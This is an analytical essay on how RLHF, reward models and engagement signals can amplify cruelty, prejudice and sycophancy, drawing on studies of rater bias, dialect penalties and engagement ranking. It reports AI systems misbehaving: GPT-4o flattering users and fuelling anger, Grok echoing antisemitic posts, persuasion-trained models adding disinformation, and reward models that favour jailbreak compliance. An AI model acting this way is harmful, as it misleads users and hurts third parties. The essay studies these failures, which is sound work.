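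Training can also make cruelty more common when no rater prefers it for its own sake. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies how training makes models more inclined to agree with users, but its mathematics applies to any trait. If a trait is over-represented among the replies that score highly, training more strongly for reward makes it more common. For example, raters may reward verses only for being funny. If the funniest verses the starting model writes also tend to be the cruellest, training will produce more cruelty. The size of the shift depends partly on how varied the starting model's replies are, since training has little to amplify if the model almost never mocks an accent.

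### Helpful and harmless

A company can create hidden context by giving raters two sets of instructions. In 2022 Anthropic published comparisons it had gathered in two parts. Raters chose the more helpful and honest reply in one part and the more harmless reply in the other, which in practice often meant one that didn't go along with a harmful request. A rater might pick the cruel verse under the first instruction, because the pupil asked for it, but reject it under the second. If a developer trains a single reward model on both parts, the instruction behind each label becomes hidden context.

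Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect by training three reward models, one on the helpfulness data, one on the harmlessness data, and one on both. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt was paired with a safe reply and a harmful one, and they counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher. The model trained on helpfulness did so for 52% of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for under 4%, and the one trained on both for 25%.

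On ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model picked the reply that raters had found more helpful only about half the time, no better than chance. The pooled model picked it 68% of the time and the helpfulness model 73%. The pooled model was therefore much more useful than the harmlessness model, but none of its inputs indicated when a request called for the harmlessness standard. Harmful replies to jailbreaks are generally more helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked, so the helpfulness labels favour them.

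These results are from 2023 and use a data set from 2022, so they are good evidence of how pooling can go wrong but not of how often current assistants comply with harmful requests. The paper also offers a way to detect the problem by training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of one. In one version of this method, the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were pooled. A developer who saw such a drop would know that something outside the replies was influencing the raters, but not whether it was a second set of instructions, a group of raters with different tastes, or malice. Using the predicted ranges to correct the scores is a separate step.

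## How does prejudice among raters turn into harm to whole groups?

Raters can skew a reward model without wishing anyone ill. Suppose a rater compares two replies to a question about volcanoes, one in standard English and one phrased the way Daniel's family speaks, and finds the second a little less impressive. If enough raters react like this, the model learns to score that way of speaking lower wherever it appears, even though neither reply mentions Daniel. The result is group-directed harm, which is harm spread thinly over the members of a group.

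For example, an employer has an assistant score job applications and interviews everyone above a cutoff that 10% of applicants normally reach. The scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the assistant marks applications in Daniel's dialect 2 points lower than equally good ones in standard English. No applicant would notice a 2-point difference, but only about 7% of the dialect's speakers now reach the cutoff. Roughly 300 in every 10,000 therefore lose an interview, and none of them can tell that the bias was the reason. When a pupil reads out a cruel verse, by contrast, Daniel knows that somebody has mocked him and can complain. Any rater who read the verse could also tell what was wrong with it, but the bias in the scoring shows only when somebody compares thousands of scores.

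Some raters will vote against the cruel verse because they feel sorry for Daniel, but few have any reason to care which of two paragraphs about volcanoes wins. Suppose 10 raters in 100 always pick the paragraph in standard English and the other 90 choose at random. Standard English then wins by 55 votes to 45 on average. As before, training at β = 10 turns that lead into 88% of the model's answers, so a tenth of the raters can largely decide the outcome when nobody consistently opposes them.

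### Raters' attitudes and their labels

There is good evidence that people's attitudes affect how they label text. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were, and then to fill in questionnaires about their beliefs. One measured racist beliefs, such as resentment of minorities or the denial that racial inequality exists. Participants who scored higher on it rated the five posts that expressed prejudice against black people as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so these beliefs accounted statistically for about a third of the variation in the ratings. These participants were also more likely to find posts in African American English toxic.

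A rater's race made less difference. On a five-point scale, black participants rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 for offensiveness on average and white participants 3.59, and the two groups' racism ratings did not differ significantly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour hiring raters from the groups that a harm affects, but for these posts the raters' beliefs would have mattered more.

In a second study, closer to an ordinary labelling job, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters for each. Racist beliefs were again linked to lower ratings, though the statistical evidence was weaker, perhaps because the study used a single question instead of the full questionnaire. Sap and colleagues also looked at Perspective API, a widely used program that scores text for toxicity. On prejudiced posts, its scores were closer to the ratings of people with strong racist beliefs than to those of other participants.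 This similarity is not evidence of who labelled the program's training data.

These participants judged posts one at a time, whereas the raters who train assistants choose between two replies. The comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022 are a more direct source. *SEAL* (2024) classified about 160,800 of them and found that 1.3% of the replies raters chose were discriminatory, compared with 2.4% of those they rejected. For insults, the figures were 0.4% and 1.1%. Raters therefore tended to reject open prejudice, but they still chose about a third of the discriminatory replies, and may have chosen some of those only because the other reply was worse.

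Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the same data by hand and by machine and ran experiments on how the data affect model safety. They conclude that training on the data can make a model's safety behaviour differ between demographic groups. They attribute this to poor data quality and to flaws in the data set's concept of harm, neither of which requires hostile raters.

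### What reward models score lower

Researchers can also test finished reward models without knowing who the raters were. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models. One test used 493 questions from American opinion surveys and the answers that 60 social groups gave. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a question and turned the scores into probabilities. She then measured how far these probabilities were from the share of each group that chose each answer. The resulting alignment score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the greatest possible mismatch.

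On a second set of opinions, from people in a study of chatbot conversations, alignment with respondents overall ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, depending mainly on the reward model. The order of the groups was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.67 between two models' rankings on the American surveys. The models came closest to the opinions of people from the American South and people with little formal education, and were also relatively close to those of people earning under $30,000 a year. They were further from the opinions of some religious groups and people at the political extremes. If raters' contempt for the poor were driving the scores, one would expect a different order. A low rank is also weak evidence of harm, because a model can be far from a group's opinions on science or politics without giving people in that group lower scores.

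Stereotype tests come closer to measuring harm. One question in a test called BBQ describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell, unless the text adds that one of them confessed. One of the seven models, Beaver, never gave that answer the top score anywhere in the test, and another, Pythia-1B, tended to favor it even when the text gave enough information to answer the question. All seven did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women.

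A second test, StereoSet, offers a stereotyped sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype, and a nonsensical one. For every group, UltraRM, which had done well on BBQ, gave the highest score to the stereotyped sentence more often than to the contradicting one. Three models chose the nonsensical sentence about as often as each of the others, which suggests that they were too weak to understand the question. The models did not share a prejudice, and a good result on one test did not guarantee a good result on the other.

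Elle then tried to correct the models with prompts, such as telling them to answer as a woman would. Across 180 groups and three wordings of the instruction, the effects were tiny, and most models matched a group's opinions better without the instruction. On StereoSet, prompting made two models more likely to reward stereotypes and one less likely. Most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024, the models were small, and Elle did not train any language models with them, so the results don't show how much of this bias would reach users.

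### Dialect

In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested 17 reward models on African American Language, their name for the dialect in the posts that Sap and colleagues studied. They used software to translate the prompts and replies in 1,843 comparisons from mainstream American English into the dialect, then checked whether each model still gave the better reply the higher score. All 17 became less accurate, by four percentage points on average and seven at worst, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one comparison, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model favoured a refusal in mainstream English, but in the dialect it favoured a reply that gave out a number. Errors like this can hurt third parties as well as the dialect's speakers.

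Mire and colleagues also compared each model's scores for the same reply in both forms. Every model scored the mainstream version higher, with moderate to large effect sizes of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But when they repeated the test on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, some models scored mainstream English higher, slightly more models scored the dialect higher, and many showed no strong difference.

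The machine translations may have exaggerated the effect. In an earlier check, students who spoke the dialect rated texts from the same kind of software only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and a reward model might mark a reply down for awkward wording rather than for its dialect. The texts that people wrote were unlike what a reward model normally scores, because most came from social media and none had a prompt. The loss of accuracy is the stronger finding, but it also depends on the translations.

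### Sex and race

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, tested how a short opening statement, such as "I am a woman," changes the score a reward model gives the same answer. They trained the model on Reddit users' answers to legal questions, treating the answer with more upvotes as the preferred one. The model scored an answer higher with "I am a woman" than without it 98.8% of the time. Answers starting with "I am a woman" scored higher than those starting with "I am a man" about 90% of the time, and "I am black" scored higher than "I am white" 79% of the time. Adding "I am a woman" to the worse of two answers cut the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points.

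Results with other Reddit data went in much the same direction. But reward models trained on Anthropic's comparisons usually scored a reply highest when it had no personal statement, and they favoured "I am white" over "I am black". Hostility to women or black people can't explain the Reddit results. Kumar and colleagues suggest that personal statements look unnatural in Anthropic's data, where a machine wrote the replies. The Reddit models may have learned instead that good answers sound like a person, though that wouldn't explain why the woman's statement scored higher than the man's.

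In image generation, researchers have traced a skew from the raters to the output. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studied two collections of comparisons in which people chose the picture that better matched a caption. When one picture showed a man and the other a woman, raters in the first collection favoured men for 18 of 26 activities, and raters in the second favoured women for 11 of 18. Neither split is strong evidence of a general preference. If a coin toss decided each activity, a split at least as uneven as the first would occur about once in 13 tries, and one at least as uneven as the second about half the time.

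The skew grew during training. Both reward models started from the same image model, which scored pictures of women 0.07 standard deviations higher than pictures of men. After training, the model trained on the first collection favoured men by 0.60, and the one trained on the second favoured women by 0.12. Cai and colleagues then used each reward model to tune a video generator. When the prompt named a person's ethnic group but not their sex, the untuned generator showed men in about 90% of its videos. Tuning with the first reward model raised this to 96%, and tuning with the second lowered it to 69%.

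The researchers also built two artificial sets of 2.94 million comparisons each, one in which the man's picture always won and one in which the woman's did. Tuning with the reward model from the first set produced videos with 98% men, compared with 65% for the second. The sets contained the same pictures, so the labels must have caused the difference. This shows that skewed labels can change how a system portrays a group. But no real set of raters is this one-sided, and even labels that always favoured women left men in the majority.

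### Prejudice, pretraining or accident

A reward model's bias could come from prejudiced raters, from pretraining, or from chance features of the data. Pretraining can contribute because developers build reward models from pretrained language models. Each explanation implies a different result when a developer changes one thing at a time.

| Source of the bias | Different base model | Raters with different attitudes | Surface features balanced |
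|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' prejudice | Bias stays | Bias changes with the attitudes | Bias stays |
| Pretraining | Bias changes | Bias stays | Bias stays |
| Chance features of the data | Bias stays | Bias stays | Bias shrinks |

Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of the base model. Before training, each base model had its own biases. For example, Flan-T5-Large strongly favoured "white" over "hispanic", and Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on the same Reddit data, all of them favoured "woman" and "black", though to different degrees. This suggests that the direction of the bias came from the data. The reward models that Cai and colleagues studied also support this conclusion, since they shared a base model but differed after training on different data.

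*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence for pretraining as a source of bias. It examined ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, using an earlier method in which a reward model scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to a question. In the earlier work, when the question asked for the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. The ten models showed the same general pattern, with Llama-based models ranking words about individual achievement higher and Gemma-based models ranking words about relationships higher.

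When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data, the gap between the models narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through. Narrowing it further took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then models based on a third family, Qwen, remained different. The study measured broad values, not prejudice against groups, so it shows that a base model's leanings can survive preference training but doesn't show that racial or dialect bias does. Kumar and colleagues also found that training brought models closer together, and the two studies differ mainly in how far.

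Prejudice can also come from pretraining. Xiao and colleagues found that the starting model's biases can survive RLHF. The video generator's 90% share of men came from those biases.

Chance features of the data are harder to rule out. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection that developers use to train many open reward models. When only one of two replies contained jargon, raters had chosen it only 54% of the time. Yet when the researchers rewrote replies to add jargon and little else, the reward models trained on this collection disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs. When the researchers added training examples in which the distorted reply lost, the average disagreement across five such features fell only from 39% to 33%.

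A dialect could acquire a penalty in the same way. If the few replies in Daniel's dialect also happened to be short or careless, a reward model might learn to mark down the dialect, even though every rater had been judging how careful the replies were. Mire and colleagues point to a related cause. African American Language is rare in the data that train reward models, so the models have little chance to learn what its speakers value. Leaving a group out of the data may well be unjust, but it can happen without any rater being prejudiced.

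An experiment could separate the three explanations. A developer could measure raters' attitudes with a questionnaire, as Sap and colleagues did, and have the high and low scorers judge the same pairs of replies, some of which differ only in dialect. The developer would then train reward models from several base models on each group's labels, and on random labels as a control. If the high scorers' labels produced a penalty for the dialect on every base model, and the low scorers' and random labels did not, prejudice would be the best explanation. A penalty that appeared even with random labels would point to pretraining. The step from prejudice to labels and the step from labels to output both have good support, so the whole chain is plausible. But while the studies above each contain part of this design, none of them measured raters' attitudes and then trained a reward model on those raters'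 labels.

### Prejudice that raters would disown

Suppose the experiment did find prejudice. A rater who marks down Daniel's dialect out of habit, and would be embarrassed to learn of it, does not have a malicious preference, because he gets no satisfaction from the group's loss. This makes no difference to the applicants who miss an interview, and Brest would consider the result as unfair as one that came from open hostility. But removing prejudice that a rater doesn't endorse is easier to justify than removing malice. The bully really wants Daniel humiliated, so a developer who gives his wish no weight denies him something and owes a justification. The embarrassed rater was trying to pick the better reply, and correcting his label helps him do it. Even Hare, who in principle counted malice in full, would have no reason to count a rater's mistake.

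Some prejudice falls between the two. The high-scoring participants in the study by Sap and colleagues had openly agreed with the questionnaire's statements, so they would not disown those beliefs. One post they rated asked why there was no white history month. Many of them probably sincerely thought this was not racist, and nothing in the study suggests that they wanted anyone to suffer. A developer who discarded their labels would be excluding people for their opinions, probably including many who had no hostility, since conservatives in general also rated such posts as less racist.

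A rule against malicious preferences would miss raters' slips and sincere beliefs, and so most of the ways raters could cause group-directed harm. Testing what the reward model does and changing the data until the bias goes, whoever caused it, works better than looking for bad motives. Kumar and colleagues made three copies of every comparison and added randomly chosen statements of identity to the replies, so that identifying as a woman or a man no longer predicted which reply won. This sharply reduced the statements' effect on accuracy, with almost no loss of accuracy overall. Training on statements about sex also reduced the effect of statements about race, though by less. The method assumes that a writer's identity should never change which reply is better, which is reasonable for most questions but false for some, such as a request for advice from people who have been through the same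 thing.

Dialect bias is harder to correct, because somebody must first decide what an unbiased model would do. All 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested scored a mainstream reply higher than one in African American Language, even when the user had written in African American Language. That looks like the penalty in the volcano example, but Mire and colleagues also cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A developer who changed the data to produce replies in the dialect, assuming its speakers wanted them, would again be deciding for the group without asking its members.

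## What do clicks, likes and long conversations teach a model about cruelty?

Paid raters follow instructions when they judge replies, and a developer who finds a bias in their labels can hire different raters. Users who like a reply have no instructions and may not know that developers train on their likes. Developers use these signals anyway because they are free and because paid raters may not want the same things as the public.

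### From a heart to a reward

Meta did this with its Meta AI chatbot, whose users can press and hold on a reply and choose a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) picked the heart partly because users who gave more hearts were more likely to keep using the chatbot. Users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point higher share of the replies they got on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using it in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, since people who enjoy the chatbot may both tap hearts and come back.

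The researchers labelled each reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so they built a training set of a million replies in which one in ten had one. A small language model learned to predict p, the probability of a heart, from the conversation and the reply. Its loss is −log(p) for a reply with a heart and −log(1 − p) for one without. For a group of replies the model can't tell apart, the total loss is lowest when p equals the share that got hearts, so p is a forecast of popularity.

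Suppose 1,000 pupils ask for verses mocking a classmate. The assistant writes verses for 900 of them, and 9 of those pupils tap the heart. It declines the other 100 requests, and nobody taps the heart for a refusal. A model trained on these labels will score the verse above the refusal, although 99% of the pupils who got a verse gave no sign of liking it. Han and colleagues saw the general effect in their own data, where the reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. Filtering out the examples responsible barely helped, so they kept them and relied on a separate safety reward model to correct the bias.

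In the final step, the researchers trained a much larger model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt it wrote four replies, a reward model picked the best, and training made the language model more likely to give that reply, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Picking the best of four can have a strong effect. If the language model writes a cruel verse one time in ten, and the reward model always scores cruel verses highest, the chance that at least one of four replies is cruel is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. About a third of the replies the model learns from would then be cruel, and it would start the next round writing cruel verses more often.

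Besides the heart model, training used a reward model for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and one for safety, with a weight of 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. But each reward model had its own set of prompts. The safety model scored replies to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and the heart model scored replies to prompts from ordinary users. A polite request for a funny verse about Daniel would more likely appear in the second set, where the reward depends on whether the reply will please the pupil.

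Meta then tested the three versions on users, with at least a million prompts for each. A weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%, from roughly 100 to 128 in every 100,000 replies. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16% respectively, and safety scores fell too. The most heavily trained version also began to say goodbye for no reason, including in every reply to a user who typed gibberish. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the share of replies with the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

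The model learned mostly cheerfulness from the hearts. Users gave them mainly to encouraging replies and warm endings, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. This is not evidence that hearts make a model cruel. But the warmth is towards the user, and a reply can be warm to the pupil while being cruel about Daniel. Han and colleagues did not measure effects on people outside the conversation.

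### GPT-4o and Grok

OpenAI ran into a similar trade-off with its GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025, which added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI says it believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI lists "fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" among its other effects. The company soon withdrew the update.

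OpenAI was mainly worried about the users, but an angry user is usually angry at someone else. If the pupil writes that he is furious with Daniel, he will probably give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees with him, and the assistant never receives Daniel's account of the quarrel.

The problem got through OpenAI's tests. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI released the update anyway because it did well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. Those tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage, the same kind of evidence that had skewed the training, so the company learned little new from the good results. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback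 and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That ought to reduce flattery, but it would help Daniel only if users come to regret what they did to him.

In July 2025, Grok's public account on X praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in its replies to users. xAI attributed these posts to a different mechanism, although they look like a more extreme version of the same failure. The company apologised a few days later and blamed a change to the code around the bot, live for about 16 hours, and not the language model itself. The change had added instructions to match the tone and context of the post that Grok was answering and to keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to echo extremist views that users had already expressed in the thread.

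If this is right, Grok posted these things because its developers had instructed it to be engaging, rather than because it had learned to from likes or clicks. Users would have supplied the hatred directly, much as they supplied the wishes in the later image episode. An instruction is easier to remove than a trained habit. But this explanation comes from the company, and a model that drops its usual standards when told to be engaging probably had weak ones to begin with.

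### Competing for a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for this kind of failure. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about real news stories, and were told to stay faithful to the facts. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the audience as 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two versions and chose the one it would buy, vote for or like.

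El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to reproduce only the version that most characters preferred. In text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each character had thought of the two versions. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked the output for particular kinds of misconduct. The table gives the results for text feedback. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50% of the contests between them.

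| Task | Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Contests won after training | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| | Posts with disinformation | 1.7% to 4.8% | 7.8% to 5.5% |
| | Posts encouraging harmful acts | 1.6% to 1.9% | 1.0% to 1.4% |
| Sales | Contests won after training | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| | Pitches that misrepresent | 0.9% to 1.3% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Contests won after training | 53.0% | 54.9% |
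| | Statements with disinformation | 5.7% to 7.2% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| | Statements with populist rhetoric | 26.7% to 29.9% | 23.0% to 25.0% |

The best-known result, for Qwen on a social media task, is that a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. The 7.5% is the margin above an even split of contests, and the 188.6% is disinformation's relative rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell by 29%.

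In their summary, El and Zou also pair 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. These pairs combine results from different experiments. The 6.3% came from training Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% came from text feedback. The 4.9% is also a Llama result, but the increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric are from Qwen, which gained only 2.4% more votes in that run. Training raised misconduct in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, so the direction of the finding holds, but the size of the trade-off is much less certain.

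None of the measures captures cruelty towards a particular person. The disinformation check covered only figures that were not in the source. In one example, the trained model gave 80 deaths for a bombing in which the news story had reported at least 78. The check for harmful encouragement covered violence, but also trespassing and dangerous stunts. Qwen's rise on that measure amounts to about three more posts in a set of 1,024, and three readings of the untrained model ranged from 1.4% to 2.0%, so the rise could be noise. The campaign statements come closest to a wish for harm. Before training, the model called one candidate a defender of the Constitution. After it was trained to win votes, it described him as opposing the "radical progressive left" and its assault on the Constitution.

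Some of the harm depends on which audience the language model simulates. El and Zou repeated the work with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose by nearly a fifth on average, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful acts fell by about 6%. They also tested the sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices (56%), close to the simulated figure. This confirms that training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that people would reward invented casualties or insults. As El and Zou note, real readers can draw on what they know and punish fabrication.

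Real newspaper articles provide similar evidence. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) had a language model rate 13,508 New York Times articles and checked its ratings against people's on about 1,000 of them. The more engaging articles tended to be more polarising, even after the researchers controlled for topic. When they trained a model only to write more engaging versions, those versions were also more polarising, though adding a second training objective largely prevented this.

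### Hostile posts in real feeds

Social networks were ranking posts by engagement long before chatbots learned from it, so researchers have been able to study how this affects people. In 2023, Twitter, now X, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply or linger for two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited the system that February. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

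Compared with the chronological feed, the tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to an opposing political side (0.24). Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading them (0.17). They said they wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (0.06), but its political tweets less (0.18). In Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the site. Ranking by attention had therefore given participants political tweets that they said they wanted less.

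To test how hostile posts affect readers, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the feeds of 1,256 X users during the American election campaign. They reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Participants installed a browser extension, and a language model scored the political posts in their feeds for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for partisan violence. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. The feeds stayed unchanged for three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, which cut their exposure by 91%, and added hostile posts to other participants'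 feeds, which raised it by 23%. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer and people who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with at least three years of change in American attitudes. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals that come close to zero. Anger while reading fell by about five points among people who saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about five among those who saw more, but this effect had gone by the final survey.

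The effect on engagement is better evidence of what users want. Showing people more or fewer hostile posts made no statistically significant difference to how often they opened X, how long they stayed, or how much they liked and reposted. The differences in likes were in the direction we would expect if users had an appetite for hostility. The group shown more hostile posts liked 5.5% of what it saw, against 4.5% in its control group, and the group shown fewer liked 4.2%, against 5.0%. A larger study might detect a small appetite. Participants had also agreed to use X every day, so the experiment could hardly show whether anyone would have quit out of boredom.

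Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A ranking system may therefore promote hostility partly by promoting politics, since about a third of the political posts in these feeds were hostile. A reward model could learn to penalize Daniel's dialect by a similar accident.

### What people click and what they endorse

People stop at a vicious post because it shocks them, they know the victim, or they want to argue. Suppose somebody posts the verse about Daniel. Daniel reads it six times, his sister writes a furious reply, and a friend spends two minutes wondering whether to report it. A system that predicts replies and time spent on a post would treat all of this as success. Engagement data can include Daniel's reactions, which the raters' comparisons leave out, but it counts his distress in favour of the verse.

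Even somebody who enjoys such posts may not want them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user as two decision-makers, a deliberate one that chooses whether to open an item and an impulsive one that determines how long she stays. Suppose she watches cruel clips for ten minutes and kind ones for four, but gets more out of the kind ones. If she opens everything, an algorithm that maximises viewing time will keep sending cruel clips. To make kind clips the better choice for the algorithm, she has to open fewer than four in ten of the cruel ones while still opening every kind one, because 0.4 × 10 minutes equals the four minutes she spends on a kind clip.

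Each time she skips a clip, she gives up a little immediate fun, so the strategy is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali proves that users who don't look far enough ahead end up serving the algorithm's goal instead of their own. A small extra signal, such as a click whose only use to her is to show disapproval, greatly reduces the foresight she needs. This is a mathematical model without data from real users, but it explains how viewing time can record a preference that the viewer would disown. The model also leaves Daniel out, because only the viewer can steer the algorithm.

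Developers could instead learn from what people endorse when asked. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent, and −1 if they did not want to see them. They then built each person a feed from the ten highest-scoring of about twenty tweets. This feed was less angry and less hostile than the algorithm's, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

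The pool of tweets was small, and the algorithm had chosen about half of it, so participants may have had few polite tweets from opponents to choose from. A reader may also endorse an attack without wishing for suffering. He may want to see a politician he distrusts criticised, but be content if the politician resigned and lived happily. Asking people what they want brings developers closer to users' considered wishes, but it does not reveal motives, and it protects the people under attack only as far as readers care about them.

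Readers may lose very little from that protection. Because there were only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the first simulation broke the ties at random. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more tweets from their own side than the other feeds did. The new selection scored exactly as high on the readers' own answers as the old one.

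## What follows if wishes for harm count in full?

Choosing the less hostile of two tweets that readers valued equally did not leave those readers worse off. But when readers prefer the cruel option, either they or the people it harms will be worse off, and the developer must decide how much the readers' preference counts.

The weight k makes the consequences easy to calculate. Divide what person i gets from an outcome into two parts. One part, s_i, concerns i's own life, including any humiliation that i suffers. The other, m_i, is what i gains from other people's suffering as such. The total value of the outcome is

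W = Σ (s_i + k × m_i)

where the sum runs over all the people whom the outcome affects. Suppose somebody posts a clip that humiliates Daniel. He loses 10 units, and each of N viewers gains 0.01 from his humiliation. The clip changes the total by 0.01kN − 10, which is positive when N is greater than 1,000/k. At full weight, the clip is justified once it has more than 1,000 viewers. At k = 0.1 it needs more than 10,000, and at k = 0 no audience is large enough.

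A platform may have 300 million users, and its developer sets rules for all of them at once. Suppose a rule that allows such clips gives each user 0.01 units of malicious pleasure a year and humiliates 10,000 people, who lose 10 units each. The users gain 3 million units and the targets lose 100,000. At full weight the gain is thirty times the loss, and at k = 0.1 it is still three times the loss, so the calculation favors the rule in both cases.

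The number of users matters much less if each has a different target. If every pupil asks for a private verse about a different classmate, each new user adds a victim, so the victims' total loss grows as fast as the users' total pleasure. Giving wishes for harm full weight is most dangerous when a large crowd watches a few people suffer, as strangers on X did with the pictures of Julie Yukari.

Even k = 0 protects Daniel fully only if the viewers' whole gain is malicious. If 0.004 of each viewer's 0.01 is ordinary amusement at slapstick, that part belongs to s and counts in full, so more than 2,500 viewers would justify the clip. But an actor could provide the same amusement without hurting anyone, so at k = 0 a staged clip would always score higher than the real one. If malice counts in full, the real clip would score higher above about 1,670 viewers, because only the real one satisfies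 their malice.

### The case for full weight

A developer could have good reasons to side with Hare and count malicious wishes in full. People enjoy boxing, horror films and political satire that others find cruel, and a developer who gives less weight to whatever he finds cruel imposes his own taste on everyone who uses the product. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, similarly suggests that if the ancient Greeks had programmed their values into a superintelligence, they would have told it to seek glorious deaths in battle, and that people today may be just as wrong about something. The entry describes an alternative from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which an AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better, to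 the extent that they would then agree.

When wishes for harm get full weight, Daniel's misery counts toward the total too, and it is usually far greater than any one viewer's pleasure. Arbital expects strong feelings to protect minorities in this way. It argues that a small group strongly opposed to cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it, because most people would gain little from the cruelty.

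Excluding malicious wishes would also give a dangerous power to whoever decides which wishes are malicious. In the discussion below his post *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg imagines two animal rights activists. Todd wants animals not to suffer. Jeff wants other people to be morally pure, and will want meat eaters punished when he finds that they won't change. Nobody can tell the two apart in a political conversation, so a filter meant to exclude Jeff could easily exclude Todd. Another participant in the discussion fears that excluding anyone would make it harder for people to agree on what an AI should do, and might even lead to war. Counting every wish in full avoids both problems.

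### Whose life should a car spare?

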